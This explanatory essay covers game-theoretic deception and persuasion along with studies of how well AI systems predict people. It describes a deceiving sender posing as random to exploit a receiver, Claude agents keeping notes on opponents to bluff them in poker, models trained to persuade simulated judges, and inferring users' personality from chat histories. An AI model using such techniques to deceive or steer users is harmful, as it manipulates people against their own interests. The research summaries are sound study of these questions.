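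If j opens a door after two growls from the same side, i can also work out that j has a 74.5% chance of opening one in the third round. The tiger would then move, and everything i had heard about its location would be out of date. A player that treated j as constant background noise would miss this.

### A sender that passes as random

An agent can exploit another that reasons less deeply. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) simulates this in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

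The paper calls the number of levels an agent can represent the agent's *depth of mentalising*. The count starts at −1, for agents that don't model anyone, so a depth-0 agent corresponds to a level-1 player in the guessing game.

The receiver has depth 0 and thinks the sender must be one of three depth −1 types. One type makes offers at random. The other two have a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5 and gain only from deals that leave them with more than that. These threshold senders start low and raise their offers when the receiver refuses, so the receiver does best to keep refusing until they won't go any higher. Refusing a random sender doesn't affect its next offer, so the receiver does best to accept any offer it makes.

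The actual sender also has a threshold, but it has depth 1, so it can simulate all of this reasoning. It opens with a relatively high offer, which a threshold sender would almost never make. The receiver concludes that the offers are random and stops bargaining, and the sender then cuts its offers sharply. This is a form of opponent shaping, because the sender plans its offers by weighing what each one earns now against its effect on the receiver's beliefs and later choices.

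Low offers should make the receiver suspicious, because they are exactly what a threshold sender would make. Alon and colleagues explain the receiver's failure by noting that a random sender is equally likely to make any offer, so a run of low offers fits it as well as any other run. This explanation leaves out the comparison that Bayes' rule requires between how likely a random sender and a threshold sender are to make those offers.

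The table shows one way the sender can get around this. The offers are made up for illustration, but the threshold senders follow the paper's rules, with softmax choices at β = 10. The receiver accepts every offer and initially assigns a 50% probability to the sender being random.

| Round | Offer | Probability if random | Probability if threshold | Belief that sender is random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
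| 1 | 0.5 | 9% | 1.2% | 89% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9% | 64% | 53% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 9% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 9% | 73% | 100% |
| 5–12 | 0.1 | 9% | 100% | 100% |

The second offer almost undoes the effect of the first. If the sender offered 0.1 again in round 3, the receiver's belief that it was random would fall to 9%. But a threshold sender never offers more than the receiver has just accepted, so raising the offer to 0.2 reduces the probability of both threshold types to zero. Because Bayes' rule works by multiplication, that probability stays at zero, even though the offers from round 4 onwards fit a threshold sender far better than a random one. The sender keeps 10.3 of the 12 units, whereas a random sender would keep 6 on average.

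A depth-0 receiver can never work out that a sender is pretending to be random. Such a sender has beliefs about the receiver's beliefs, and the receiver can't represent a sender with beliefs of that kind, so the receiver gives this possibility zero probability from the start.

In the simulations, the receiver considered the random type more likely than the threshold types throughout the game. A sender with a threshold of 0.1 kept on average 40% more than the receiver expected, and one with a threshold of 0.5 kept 70% more.

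In these results, the deceiving sender knew how deeply the receiver reasoned, which types it was considering and how noisy its choices were. The deception also works only if the receiver would treat at least one of those types more generously than the sender's real type. A person trying to deceive a stranger this way would have to guess all of this.

### Four conditions for deception

Alon and colleagues use this kind of case to define deception. They call a policy deceptive if it meets four conditions:

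- **Incentive compatibility:** the deceiver expects to gain at least as much from this policy as from any other.
- **Epistemic manipulation:** for some period, the target considers a false type at least as likely as the deceiver's true type.
- **Behavioural causality:** the false belief leads the target to a choice that is worse for the target and better for the deceiver than the choice it would have made if it had seen through the trick.
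- **Cognitive dominance:** the deceiver reasons more deeply than the target, so the target can't recognise what is happening.

The depth-1 sender meets all four conditions. The third is hard to measure because the target can't calculate what it would have done with a better model. The paper instead measures the gap between the reward the target expected and the reward it received, but bad luck can also produce such a gap.

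The fourth condition seems too narrow for deception in general. A poker player who bluffs an equally clever opponent is still trying to cause a false belief for gain, even if the opponent knows that players bluff. In another respect, the paper uses "deception" very broadly. It counts the receiver as deceptive when it refuses a threshold sender's low offers to get better ones, although that sender doesn't model the receiver and only adjusts a range of offers.

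### When both sides predict

The receiver could protect itself by adding depth-1 senders to its list, which would make it a depth-2 agent, but a depth-3 sender could then exploit it. Whatever the receiver's depth k, an agent of depth k + 1 has beliefs about it. To be ready for every opponent, an agent would need a model of the opponent that contained the opponent's complete model of the agent, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this to the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program will ever stop, which no program can solve.

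The game of matching pennies shows the difficulty. Anne and Ben each show one side of a coin. Anne wins if the sides match, and Ben wins if they differ. Suppose each can perfectly predict the other's move and respond to it. If Ben is going to show heads, Anne will show heads, so Ben should show tails, so Anne should show tails, and so on. No pair of moves lets both players predict correctly and respond in the best way. They can do both only if each shows heads at random half of the time and the other predicts that probability instead of the move itself.

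Playing a game repeatedly doesn't necessarily teach players to predict each other. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) considered players who know their own payoffs but not their opponent's, and who always choose the best action given their predictions. They proved that in some games such players can't learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. For some positive fraction of the time, the predicted probability of an action differs substantially from the real one. When a player acts on a prediction, the opponent sees the action and may change its next move, which would make the prediction wrong.

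*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gave a more hopeful answer. An agent that uses Bayes' rule can learn to predict others if it starts by giving some positive probability to what they are actually doing. Game theorists call this having a *grain of truth*, and the receiver in the ultimatum game doesn't have one. A grain of truth is hard to guarantee because a list of all reasonable opponents must also include opponents who use the same list to choose their best response.

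The paper constructs such a list with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program will do, even if the program consults the same oracle. When any definite answer would make itself false, as in matching pennies, the oracle answers at random, with probabilities that keep its answers consistent. The list includes every policy a computer could carry out, as well as the best responses to beliefs about the list.

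This still doesn't guarantee good play, because an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward may never try the actions that would correct its beliefs. The paper shows that agents converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium if they use *Thompson sampling*, which means picking one hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and acting on it for a while. This doesn't contradict Foster and Young's result, because a Thompson sampler sometimes acts on a hypothesis it considers unlikely, while their players never do.

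No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly, but a computer can approximate one as closely as desired. A modeller may also find little to exploit at equilibrium. In matching pennies, each player ends up knowing only that the other shows heads about half the time.

The limit on depth applies to agents that predict others only through nested beliefs. A shallow agent can still keep track of the offers it receives. In the example above, the 12 offers averaged 0.14, while a random sender's offers average 0.5. A receiver who compared these averages could notice that something was wrong without knowing what. The defence that Alon and colleagues propose relies on this kind of check.

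### Does the deeper reasoner always win?

In the second game that Alon and colleagues simulated, one player picks a row of a payoff table and the other picks a column. The table is one of two, chosen at random. The row player may know which one it is, but the column player doesn't. Each number in the table is the amount the row player wins and the column player loses. Neither player sees any payoffs until the end.

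| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

An informed row player who expects the column player to choose at random plays top in Table 1 and bottom in Table 2. A depth-0 column player can therefore infer the table from the row and choose the column where it loses nothing, which is middle in Table 1 and left in Table 2. A depth-1 row player exploits this inference by playing bottom in Table 1. The column player concludes that they are in Table 2 and chooses left, and the row player wins 4. On average, the depth-1 player earned 7 points more than its opponent. But a depth-2 column player recognises the bluff, chooses right and wins 2 each time.

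In each of these pairings, the deeper player guesses correctly about its opponent. But if a depth-2 column player meets an honest row player in Table 2, it sees bottom, assumes the move is a bluff, concludes that they are in Table 1 and chooses right. It loses 2 each time. A depth-0 player would have believed the honest move and lost nothing.

Rock-paper-scissors has the same problem. If a level-0 player favours rock, level 1 plays paper, level 2 plays scissors and level 3 plays rock. The level-3 player has done the most thinking, but makes the same move as the level-0 player and loses to level 1.

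Alon (2026), in *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, summarises earlier modelling work in which agents that reasoned at high depth resisted manipulation better but became prone to reading intentions into random or harmless behaviour, which Alon compares to paranoia. In a related model of buying and selling, a buyer pretends to be interested in the item she likes less, and a seller who anticipates this learns to ignore her behaviour. The seller in the carpet shop could protect himself from feigned interest in the same way, but he would also learn nothing from a buyer whose interest was real.

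Extra depth also takes more computation. According to Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, an agent that considers M models at each level has to solve on the order of Mˡ single-agent problems to reason at depth l. With ten models per level, that is about 10 problems at depth 1 and 1,000 at depth 3, and each can be hard to solve.

Each further level of reasoning seems to bring less benefit while taking more effort. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How Much Does It Help to Know What She Knows You Know?*, simulated four competitive games. Agents that used one or two levels of reasoning about the opponent's mind clearly beat agents that used fewer, but a third level added little. Against opponents like Nagel's players, a third step would have lowered the chance of winning, because it leads to a guess of 15 when the best guess was about 25.

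## How well do current AI systems predict people and other AI systems?

A café owner might predict that 60% of her customers will order coffee, that Maria will usually order tea, and that Maria would switch to coffee if tea went up by 50p. The first prediction is about a population's average, the second is about an individual, and the third is about a response to something new. The owner could be right about any one of them and wrong about the others. Steering people relies on predicting their responses. To set a price for everyone, the owner only needs to know how her customers respond on average, but to make Maria a special offer, she also needs to know how Maria's response differs from the average.

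An accuracy figure means little without a baseline. If about 60% of customers order coffee, someone who always guesses "coffee" will be right about 60% of the time without knowing anything about them. People are also inconsistent, so even a customer's close friend will sometimes guess their order wrong.

### Simulating a thousand people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) compared AI predictions with both kinds of baseline. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for roughly two hours each. They also answered the General Social Survey (a long-running questionnaire on topics like politics, religion and family), took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later, the researchers tested them again to see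 how consistent they were.

The researchers then gave a language model some information about a person and asked it to respond as that person would. They withheld the answers it had to predict and dropped questions that the interview had already covered. The figures below come from a revised version of the study, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

| | Same guess for everyone | Demographics only | Interview and survey | Person's own retest |
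|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers correct | 59.3% | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Average error on personality (scale of 1 to 5) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Average error on economic games (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

On 150 survey questions, always choosing the most common answer gets about 89 right. A simulation that knows only demographics, such as a person's age, race and political orientation, gets 91. With the interview and the person's other survey answers, it gets 109. When the participants answered the questions again, they repeated 119 of their own answers. The interview and other survey answers therefore close about two-thirds of the gap between choosing the most common answer and matching the participants' own consistency. They close about half of the gap on personality and don't help at all on the games.

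An earlier version of the study became known for a figure of 85%, which *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains was the simulations' accuracy divided by the participants' accuracy in reproducing their own answers. On that scale, the best simulations in the table score 92%, but always guessing the most common answer scores 75%.

A predictor can also be right more often than a person's own answers match from one day to another. Suppose Maria would say yes to some question on 80% of days. Her answers on two random days match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but always predicting yes would be right 80% of the time. So predictions may have room to improve by more than the gap between 72.8% and 79.5%.

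Some of the accuracy comes from answers that participants had already given in their interviews. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews directly contain the answer to about one in ten survey questions and give a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each two-hour interview transcript, accuracy from the interview alone fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

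Decision trees, an older statistical method, did about as well as the language model, reaching 72.6% using demographics and the person's other survey answers. But the trees had to learn from other participants' answers to the same question, so they couldn't have predicted answers to a question nobody had asked before.

The study also compared the simulations with a generic one, given no information about the person, to check whether they captured individuals. The version given only demographics matched the generic simulation 75% of the time and the real person 61% of the time. The version given the interview and survey matched the real person more often than it matched the generic simulation (73% versus 64%).

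Other studies of *digital twins* (simulations of specific people) have found weaker results. Tianyi Peng and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to about 500 questions and tested them in 19 new studies. On average, the twins' answers correlated with the real people's answers at only about 0.2, so they accounted for about 4% of the differences between people. The choice of questions probably explains part of the gap. The General Social Survey asks mostly about settled opinions and circumstances, which people tend to reveal elsewhere, while many of the twin studies asked for reactions to something unfamiliar.

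### Getting the average right

A model can predict individuals fairly well and still misrepresent the population. Suppose 70% of people with a certain background would answer yes to a question. A model that predicts yes for each of them is right 70% of the time, but everyone in its simulated population answers yes.

Park and colleagues found this kind of narrowing. Answers from simulations given only demographics varied 70% as much as the participants' answers, and richer information raised this to 87%. Ideology was also too strongly correlated with other attitudes in the simulations. The average correlation was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 in the demographic simulations and 0.38 in the richer ones.

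The predicted average answer to a question was off by 0.31 standard deviations with demographics and 0.16 with the richer information. On a yes-or-no question with an even split, 0.16 standard deviations is 8 percentage points. That is accurate enough for a rough picture of public opinion, but many elections are decided by smaller margins. Reaching that accuracy also required a two-hour interview with every member of the sample, and anyone who can arrange those interviews could ask people the question directly.

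### Predicting responses to something new

The economic games are closer to what a modeller needs to predict to steer people, because they show what people do when their choices have consequences. In the dictator game, for instance, one player decides how much money to share with another. None of the prompted simulations predicted choices in the games better than guessing the average for everyone. The simulated players came closer than the participants to maximising their own earnings, and giving the simulations more information about a person didn't correct this.

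Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture people's self-image and stated values, but not how those values translate into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. A smaller model they trained on other participants' choices had a lower error, 0.24, but it did so by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone.

The five psychology experiments tested responses more directly, by changing something for one group of participants and measuring how their responses differed from another group's. One experiment looked at how people assign blame depending on whether they think an act was intentional. The simulations with the richest information mostly ranked the five effects correctly, and the correlation between simulated and real effect sizes was 0.92. With only five experiments, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation is about 0.2 to 0.99.

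The simulations also exaggerated the effects, typically by a factor of 4.9, or 8.2 when given only demographics. In one experiment, the real effect was close to zero, but the simulations given only demographics produced a clear one. The exaggeration arises partly because researchers calculate effect size by dividing the difference between the groups by the spread of individual answers. If simulated people's answers vary too little, the effect size is too large even when the difference between the groups is correct. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a researcher who trusted an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people needed.

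These experiments could only test predictions of average responses. Nobody can observe how a participant in one group would have answered in the other, so the results don't show whether a simulation can predict which people an intervention would affect. Predicting how a particular person will respond to a new message is therefore the least established of these abilities, although personalised steering depends on it. Someone who wants to steer a large population only needs to predict average responses, and can also try two messages on real people and compare the results.

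Marcel Binz and colleagues made a more ambitious attempt to predict behaviour in new situations with Centaur, a language model they described in *Nature* in 2025. They trained it on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly all of the experiments, it predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data better than specialised psychological models did. It also did well in some experiments whose cover story or structure differed from those in its training data.

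Critics then removed or replaced the instructions that explained the task. In some tasks, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models, even though it no longer had information about what the people were trying to do. It may have been extrapolating from each participant's earlier choices in the same session, for example from a tendency to repeat a choice. Other critics had Centaur complete whole experiments by itself and found that its behaviour differed from people's. Predicting one choice at a time is easier, because the model is given all of the person's actual earlier choices.

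### Inferring personality from conversations

Many people tell a chatbot about their work, health and relationships, though few would sit through a two-hour interview for someone who wants to influence them. In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 users. They trained a classifier to place each user in one of three classes on each of the "Big Five" traits (agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability, extraversion and openness). The users' scores on a standard personality test served as the correct answers.

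An AI classifier predicted people's personality traits from their chat histories with up to 61% accuracy, according to Desmarais (2026) in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*. It was most accurate on agreeableness and emotional stability, did poorly on conscientiousness, and improved with longer chat histories. GeekWeek's *AI poprawnie odgaduje osobowość na podstawie czatów. Może tobą manipulować* gives the full range as 35.0% to 61.8%, depending on the data.

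These percentages are hard to interpret without the size of each class. If the three classes are equal, random guessing is right 33% of the time, so 35% is barely better than chance and 61.8% is much better. But if 60% of users fall into the middle class on some trait, someone who always guesses that class will be right 60% of the time. Cögendez and colleagues claim only that their classifier beats random guessing "in multiple cases". They highlight extraversion, where conversations about relationships and personal reflection improved accuracy by 44% relative to the baseline. If that baseline was one in three, the classifier was right about 48% of the time.

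The study shows that chat histories contain some information about personality, but not that they reveal much about any one user. The classifier was RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, so a current system might find more in the same conversations.

A chatbot can also learn about users by asking them questions. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, 2024) compared three versions of a chatbot built on GPT-4. When the chatbot acted as an ordinary assistant, its estimates of users' traits had an average correlation of 0.12 with their test scores, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in scores. When it steered the conversation towards personality, the correlation rose to 0.44, or about 20% of the variation. A third version, which put more emphasis on natural conversation, reached 0.22. Users found these last two versions equally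 pleasant and natural.

Personality is also only part of a target's type. A low score for openness might suggest that the woman who eats at café B prefers familiar places, but it wouldn't reveal whether she knows that café A has reopened. Testing whether this kind of personal data makes persuasion stronger requires separate experiments.

### Describing beliefs and acting on them

Psychologists traditionally use *false-belief* stories to test whether children understand other people's beliefs. In these stories, a character puts an object in one place and leaves, and someone else moves it. A child who understands that the character didn't see the move will expect her to look in the old place. By 2024, GPT-4 could match adults on some collections of these stories, but the stories had probably been in its training data, as Keller and Eisenmann explain in *Understanding Large Language Models*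 (2026). On forty new stories by another researcher, GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-olds.

Small changes to the stories also caused mistakes. In one classic version, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. In 2023, Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5 still attributed the false belief to her. Later researchers replied that many such errors occurred because the models didn't infer that people can see through a transparent bag. The models made far fewer mistakes when told this explicitly. A model may therefore fail a false-belief story because it doesn't infer what the person can see, even if it can reason about beliefs. It may also pass by remembering similar stories.

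A model that can describe another agent's belief may still fail to use it when choosing what to do. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested this with a written game between two teams of two. In one scenario, the player's teammate sees an apple go into a bag and leaves the room. An opponent then replaces the apple with a ball. The experimenter is about to ask the teammate what is in the bag, and a correct answer earns one point. The player can give up half a point to tell the teammate about the ball, and should do so. If the teammate already knows, the player should keep the half point. If the experimenter will ask an opponent instead, the player should say nothing or lie.

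Ackerman tested 28 language models released since May 2024, using scenarios balanced so that always choosing the same plausible action would be right half the time. When the models had to act without writing out any reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than this. Some newer ones matched or exceeded human players at judging what others knew. With written reasoning, even older models were good at judging what others knew, and the best models were nearly perfect on every task.

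Several of the newer models could describe beliefs better than they could act on them. When Ackerman asked what a mistaken teammate believed was in the container, they were right 99.7% of the time. But when they had to distinguish true beliefs from false ones and act accordingly, without writing out their reasoning, they chose correctly only 64% of the time. This rose to 97% when he replaced the story with a list of what each player knew and believed. So the models understood the rules of the game, and mainly struggled to keep track of beliefs in a form they could use. They also became less accurate when the characters' beliefs changed more often, but mostly not when irrelevant events were added, which suggests that the better models were tracking beliefs to some extent.

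The models were worst at recognising when they didn't know something. If the player leaves the room while others stay behind, the contents of the bag may have changed, so the player should pay to ask. No model did notably better than chance at this without writing out its reasoning.

For the human comparison, Ackerman tested only ten people, recruited through online groups for AI alignment researchers. He uses their results mainly to show that the tasks are possible. The game also specifies who saw what, and each character's team makes their goal obvious, whereas a modeller outside such a game has to infer both.

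### Modelling an opponent

Poker players have to work out their opponents' habits from incomplete evidence. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 play 20 sessions of up to 100 hands against each other. In half of the sessions, the agents could keep notes in a file between hands. Their notes soon progressed from labels such as "aggressive player" to conditional predictions, and some agents wrote about what their opponents thought of them. One agent noted that an opponent called Doyle tended to fold under pressure at a certain stage, and later used this to bluff Doyle into folding.

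Lin and Hou conclude that this kind of modelling requires memory, because agents without it never rose above the lowest level on the study's scale. But they graded agents by reading their memory files, and they had told the agents without memory not to create any. An agent that adapted to its opponents without writing anything down could have received the lowest grade. Sophisticated notes can also be wrong. When the researchers checked 56 of the agents' labels against how the opponents actually played, 31 (55%) pointed in the right direction, which is too close to half to rule out luck.

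There is some evidence that the notes contained real information, because agents used stronger language about opponents whose play was further from the average. The notes also seem to have affected behaviour, since agents with memory departed more often from a standard chart of which hands to play, and sometimes bluffed because they expected a particular opponent to fold. But all three agents in a session had the same access to memory, so the experiment couldn't show whether modelling opponents won them any money. The agents were also copies of one model, so they had few differences in style to discover.

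A modeller also needs to know how far to trust its predictions. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, tested this with a chess variant in which each player can secretly transfer royal status from one piece to another. Capturing the opponent's royal piece wins. On every turn, a language model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was.

The main test used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from Google. In 62 captures, it had given the captured piece more than a 50% chance of being royal, and it was right once. Joshi measured the error by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the truth, which is 1 if the piece was royal and 0 if it wasn't. Giving an ordinary piece a 70% chance produces an error of 0.49, while spreading the probability evenly over 15 pieces produces an error of only about 0.004 for each ordinary one. Across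 all captures, Flash-Lite's average error was 0.145, about seven times that of an even spread.

Larger models did better, but the comparison rests on very few captures. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 4 of the 8 cases where it was confident, and GPT-5 mini in 2 of 14. Another researcher's test of 15 models had already ranked Flash-Lite worst at judging its own confidence, so its result may be weak evidence about stronger systems.

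The task may also have been close to impossible. The opponent was a simple program that transferred its royal status at almost random times, and even a purpose-built tracker with access to the game's hidden state didn't reliably beat an even spread of probability. Flash-Lite's mistake was being confident when the evidence supported almost no conclusion. It didn't always lose as a result. In one game, it gave probabilities of 70% and 20% to two squares and zero to a third, then won because the piece it took on the third square, for ordinary tactical reasons, was the royal one.

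## How can a modeller steer a target through what the target is told?

Kamenica (2019) distinguishes three broad ways to influence what people do: change what they gain from each option, make an option easier, or give them information. The owner of café A could offer a discount, open a branch nearer the woman's office, or put up a sign saying the café is open.

She has little reason to doubt the sign, since she can try the door. Less obviously, information can also steer a target who knows that the speaker selected it to influence her. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proved that this is possible even if she knows exactly how the speaker selected it and reasons perfectly.

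### The prosecutor and the judge

In their example, the modeller is a prosecutor who gains 1 point from every conviction, and the target is a judge who gains 1 point from every correct verdict. Game theorists call them the *sender* and the *receiver*. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks the defendant is at least 50% likely to be guilty. (At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and the model assumes that she then does what the prosecutor wants.)

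The prosecutor doesn't know who is guilty either. He chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and the law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows which investigation he chose. The prosecutor's best choice is a test that flags every guilty defendant and also flags each innocent one with probability 3/7.

Out of 100 defendants, the test flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged defendant is therefore exactly 50% likely to be guilty, and the judge convicts all 60. The other 40 are certainly innocent, so she acquits them.

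| Investigation | Defendants convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% |
| One that reveals the truth | 30% | 100% |
| The prosecutor's best choice | 60% | 70% |

Nobody has lied to the judge. She knows how often the test flags innocent people, and she knows that half of the people she convicts are innocent. Using the test, she is right 70% of the time, the same as if she ignored it and acquitted everyone. The prosecutor has designed the test so that only he benefits from it.

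### Splitting a belief

Bayes' rule puts one restriction on the prosecutor. The judge's belief after the evidence has to average out to her belief before it, as it does here: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction. A sender can pick any set of beliefs with the right average and then calculate the signal that produces them:

P(signal | state) = P(state | signal) × P(signal) / P(state)

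For a flag on an innocent defendant, this gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7.

The judge's beliefs after the test must average 0.3, her initial probability of guilt. She convicts only if her belief is at least 0.5, so the prosecutor can get convictions in at most 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% of cases. His test reaches this maximum by leaving her with no suspicion of the defendants she acquits, since any remaining suspicion would reduce the share she could convict.

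For more complicated problems, the sender can draw a graph of their expected payoff against the receiver's belief and stretch a string over the top of it. The string's height at the receiver's starting belief is the highest expected payoff the sender can achieve. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more. The string rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, so its height at the starting belief of 0.3 is 0.6. Mathematicians call this string the *concave closure* of the graph.

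The prosecutor gains because the judge switches from acquittal to conviction once her belief in guilt reaches a threshold. Evidence of innocence doesn't hurt him, since she would have acquitted anyway, while evidence of guilt can lead her to convict. If she instead imposed a fine proportional to her belief in guilt, no investigation would raise the average fine, because her belief would always average 0.3.

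### What the sender has to know

The prosecutor's rule fails if the judge's threshold for convicting is even slightly higher than he assumed. Suppose she thinks that convicting an innocent person is slightly worse than acquitting a guilty one, and so convicts only if her belief in the defendant's guilt is at least 0.55. A flag raises her belief only to 0.5, so she convicts nobody. If the prosecutor had known her threshold, he could have flagged 35% of innocent defendants instead of 43%, and she would have convicted 0.3 / 0.55 = 54.5% of all defendants.

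An error in the other direction does much less harm to the prosecutor. If the judge's threshold is really 0.45, she still convicts 60% of defendants under the original rule, compared with 67% under the best rule. Robertson finds the same asymmetry in a version of the example where the judge is loss-averse, meaning that losses affect her more than equal gains. There, a prosecutor who underestimates her loss aversion can't persuade her at all.

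The sender also has to know the receiver's starting belief. If the judge thinks only 25% of defendants are guilty, a flag raises her belief to just 44%, and she acquits everyone.

Finally, the sender has to know how the receiver handles evidence. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes several common departures from Bayes' rule. One is to move only part of the way towards the correct belief. If a flag would take a perfect reasoner from 0.3 to 0.5, a judge who moves half of the way reaches only 0.4, and acquits. To get any convictions, the prosecutor needs a flag that would take a perfect reasoner to 0.7, and he can then win convictions in at most 43% of cases.

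A judge can also err by giving too little weight to how common guilt is. In one standard model of this error, she might use the square root of the prior odds, 0.65 to 1, instead of the actual odds, 0.43 to 1. The prosecutor could then flag 65% of innocent defendants, and the judge would convict 76% of all defendants. Only 54% of her verdicts would be correct, compared with 70% if she had seen no evidence. Systematic mistakes can leave a receiver worse off on average than with no evidence, which can't happen to a receiver who updates correctly and knows the sender's rule.

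### Guarding against a wrong model, or correcting it

In *robust persuasion*, a sender who is unsure about the receiver chooses a rule that works for every type the receiver might be. This can make the sender more honest. If the prosecutor knows only that the judge's threshold is between 0.5 and 0.6, he can design the test for 0.6 and be sure of convicting 50% of defendants. If he knows nothing about her threshold, only full disclosure guarantees him 30%, because she might demand certainty.

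Planning for the worst case can be too cautious when the sender has some idea of the odds. Suppose the threshold is either 0.5 or 0.6. If the prosecutor designs for 0.5, he convicts 60% of defendants when the threshold is 0.5 and none when it is 0.6. If he designs for 0.6, he convicts 50% in either case. He should therefore design for 0.5 only if he is more than five-sixths sure that the threshold is 0.5.

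Cheng and colleagues tested a similar precaution with language models. They trained three small models to argue for the prosecution in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court, against simulated judges. Some trained only against judges who followed Bayes' rule, and others against judges with a mixture of biases. The mixed training increased the average change in the judge's belief by 2.5% to 12%, and models trained this way kept some advantage when persuading GPT-5-mini, which they hadn't trained against. The gains are modest, and training against varied judges doesn't guarantee performance against the worst one.

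A sender who meets the same receiver repeatedly can also learn her type from her responses. Suppose the prosecutor knows that the judge's threshold is between 0.5 and 0.7. He first designs a test whose flag raises her probability of guilt to 0.6. If she convicts, her threshold is at most 0.6, and he tries 0.55 next. If she acquits, he tries 0.65. After five flagged cases, he knows her threshold to within 0.01. Since the tests flag about half of the defendants, this takes about ten trials.

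In 2020, Matteo Castiglioni and colleagues studied a harder version of this problem, *online Bayesian persuasion*, in which the receiver's type can change every round. They proved that a sender with a complete list of the possible types can still do nearly as well in the long run as with the best single rule chosen in hindsight, although the calculations can become impractically large.

Learning is harder if the receiver realises what is happening. The judge could acquit a few defendants she would normally convict, so that the prosecutor overestimates her threshold and brings her better evidence. The receiver in the ultimatum game did much the same by refusing low offers.

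### Talk without commitment

The prosecutor's scheme works only if the judge can rely on his reports. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitment this requires into three parts: the sender chooses a reporting rule before learning the facts, tells the receiver honestly what the rule is, and then follows it.

Some institutions come close to this. In the United States, prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, but can still decide what to investigate. Drug companies register the design of a clinical trial before they enrol any patients. Schools choose how coarse their grades will be before they know how their students will do. Kamenica and Gentzkow also give free software trials as an example, since users can see for themselves what the trial includes and how well it works.

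If the prosecutor instead learns privately who is guilty and can say whatever he likes, he will call every defendant guilty. The judge will learn nothing and acquit everyone. Commitment raises his conviction rate from zero to 60%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender with full commitment always does at least as well as one with less, so the payoff under full commitment is an upper limit on what any sender can gain by communicating with a receiver who reasons correctly.

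Messages that are free to send, bind nobody and can't be checked are called *cheap talk*. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard analysis in 1982, and *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case. A roofer, for example, inspects a roof where the damaged share of the surface is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The homeowner wants to replace exactly the damaged part, but the roofer wants her to replace 12 percentage points more. If she believed his figures, he would add 12 to each of them. If she subtracted 12, he would add 24, and so on. He therefore can't make an exact figure believable.

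He can still make a vague claim believable. In the most informative equilibrium, he reports "minor damage" below 26% and "major damage" above it. She replaces 13% of the roof in the first case and 63% in the second, the midpoints of the two ranges. If he finds exactly 26% damage, he would like her to replace 38%, which is 25 points from each of her two responses. With any less damage he prefers the smaller job, and with any more he prefers the larger one, so he has no reason to lie about the range.

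If b is the size of the conflict of interest, each range has to be 4b longer than the one below it, so fewer ranges fit as b grows. Up to seven ranges fit when the roofer wants 1 extra point, four when he wants 4, and two when he wants 12. At 25 points or more, only one range is left, and his words are what game theorists call *babbling*, talk that carries no information.

People don't follow this theory exactly. In laboratory experiments, senders tend to reveal more than it predicts, according to *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026). Receivers sometimes trust a message too much even though they know the sender's incentives, a pattern that *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) calls credulity.

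### When a lie works

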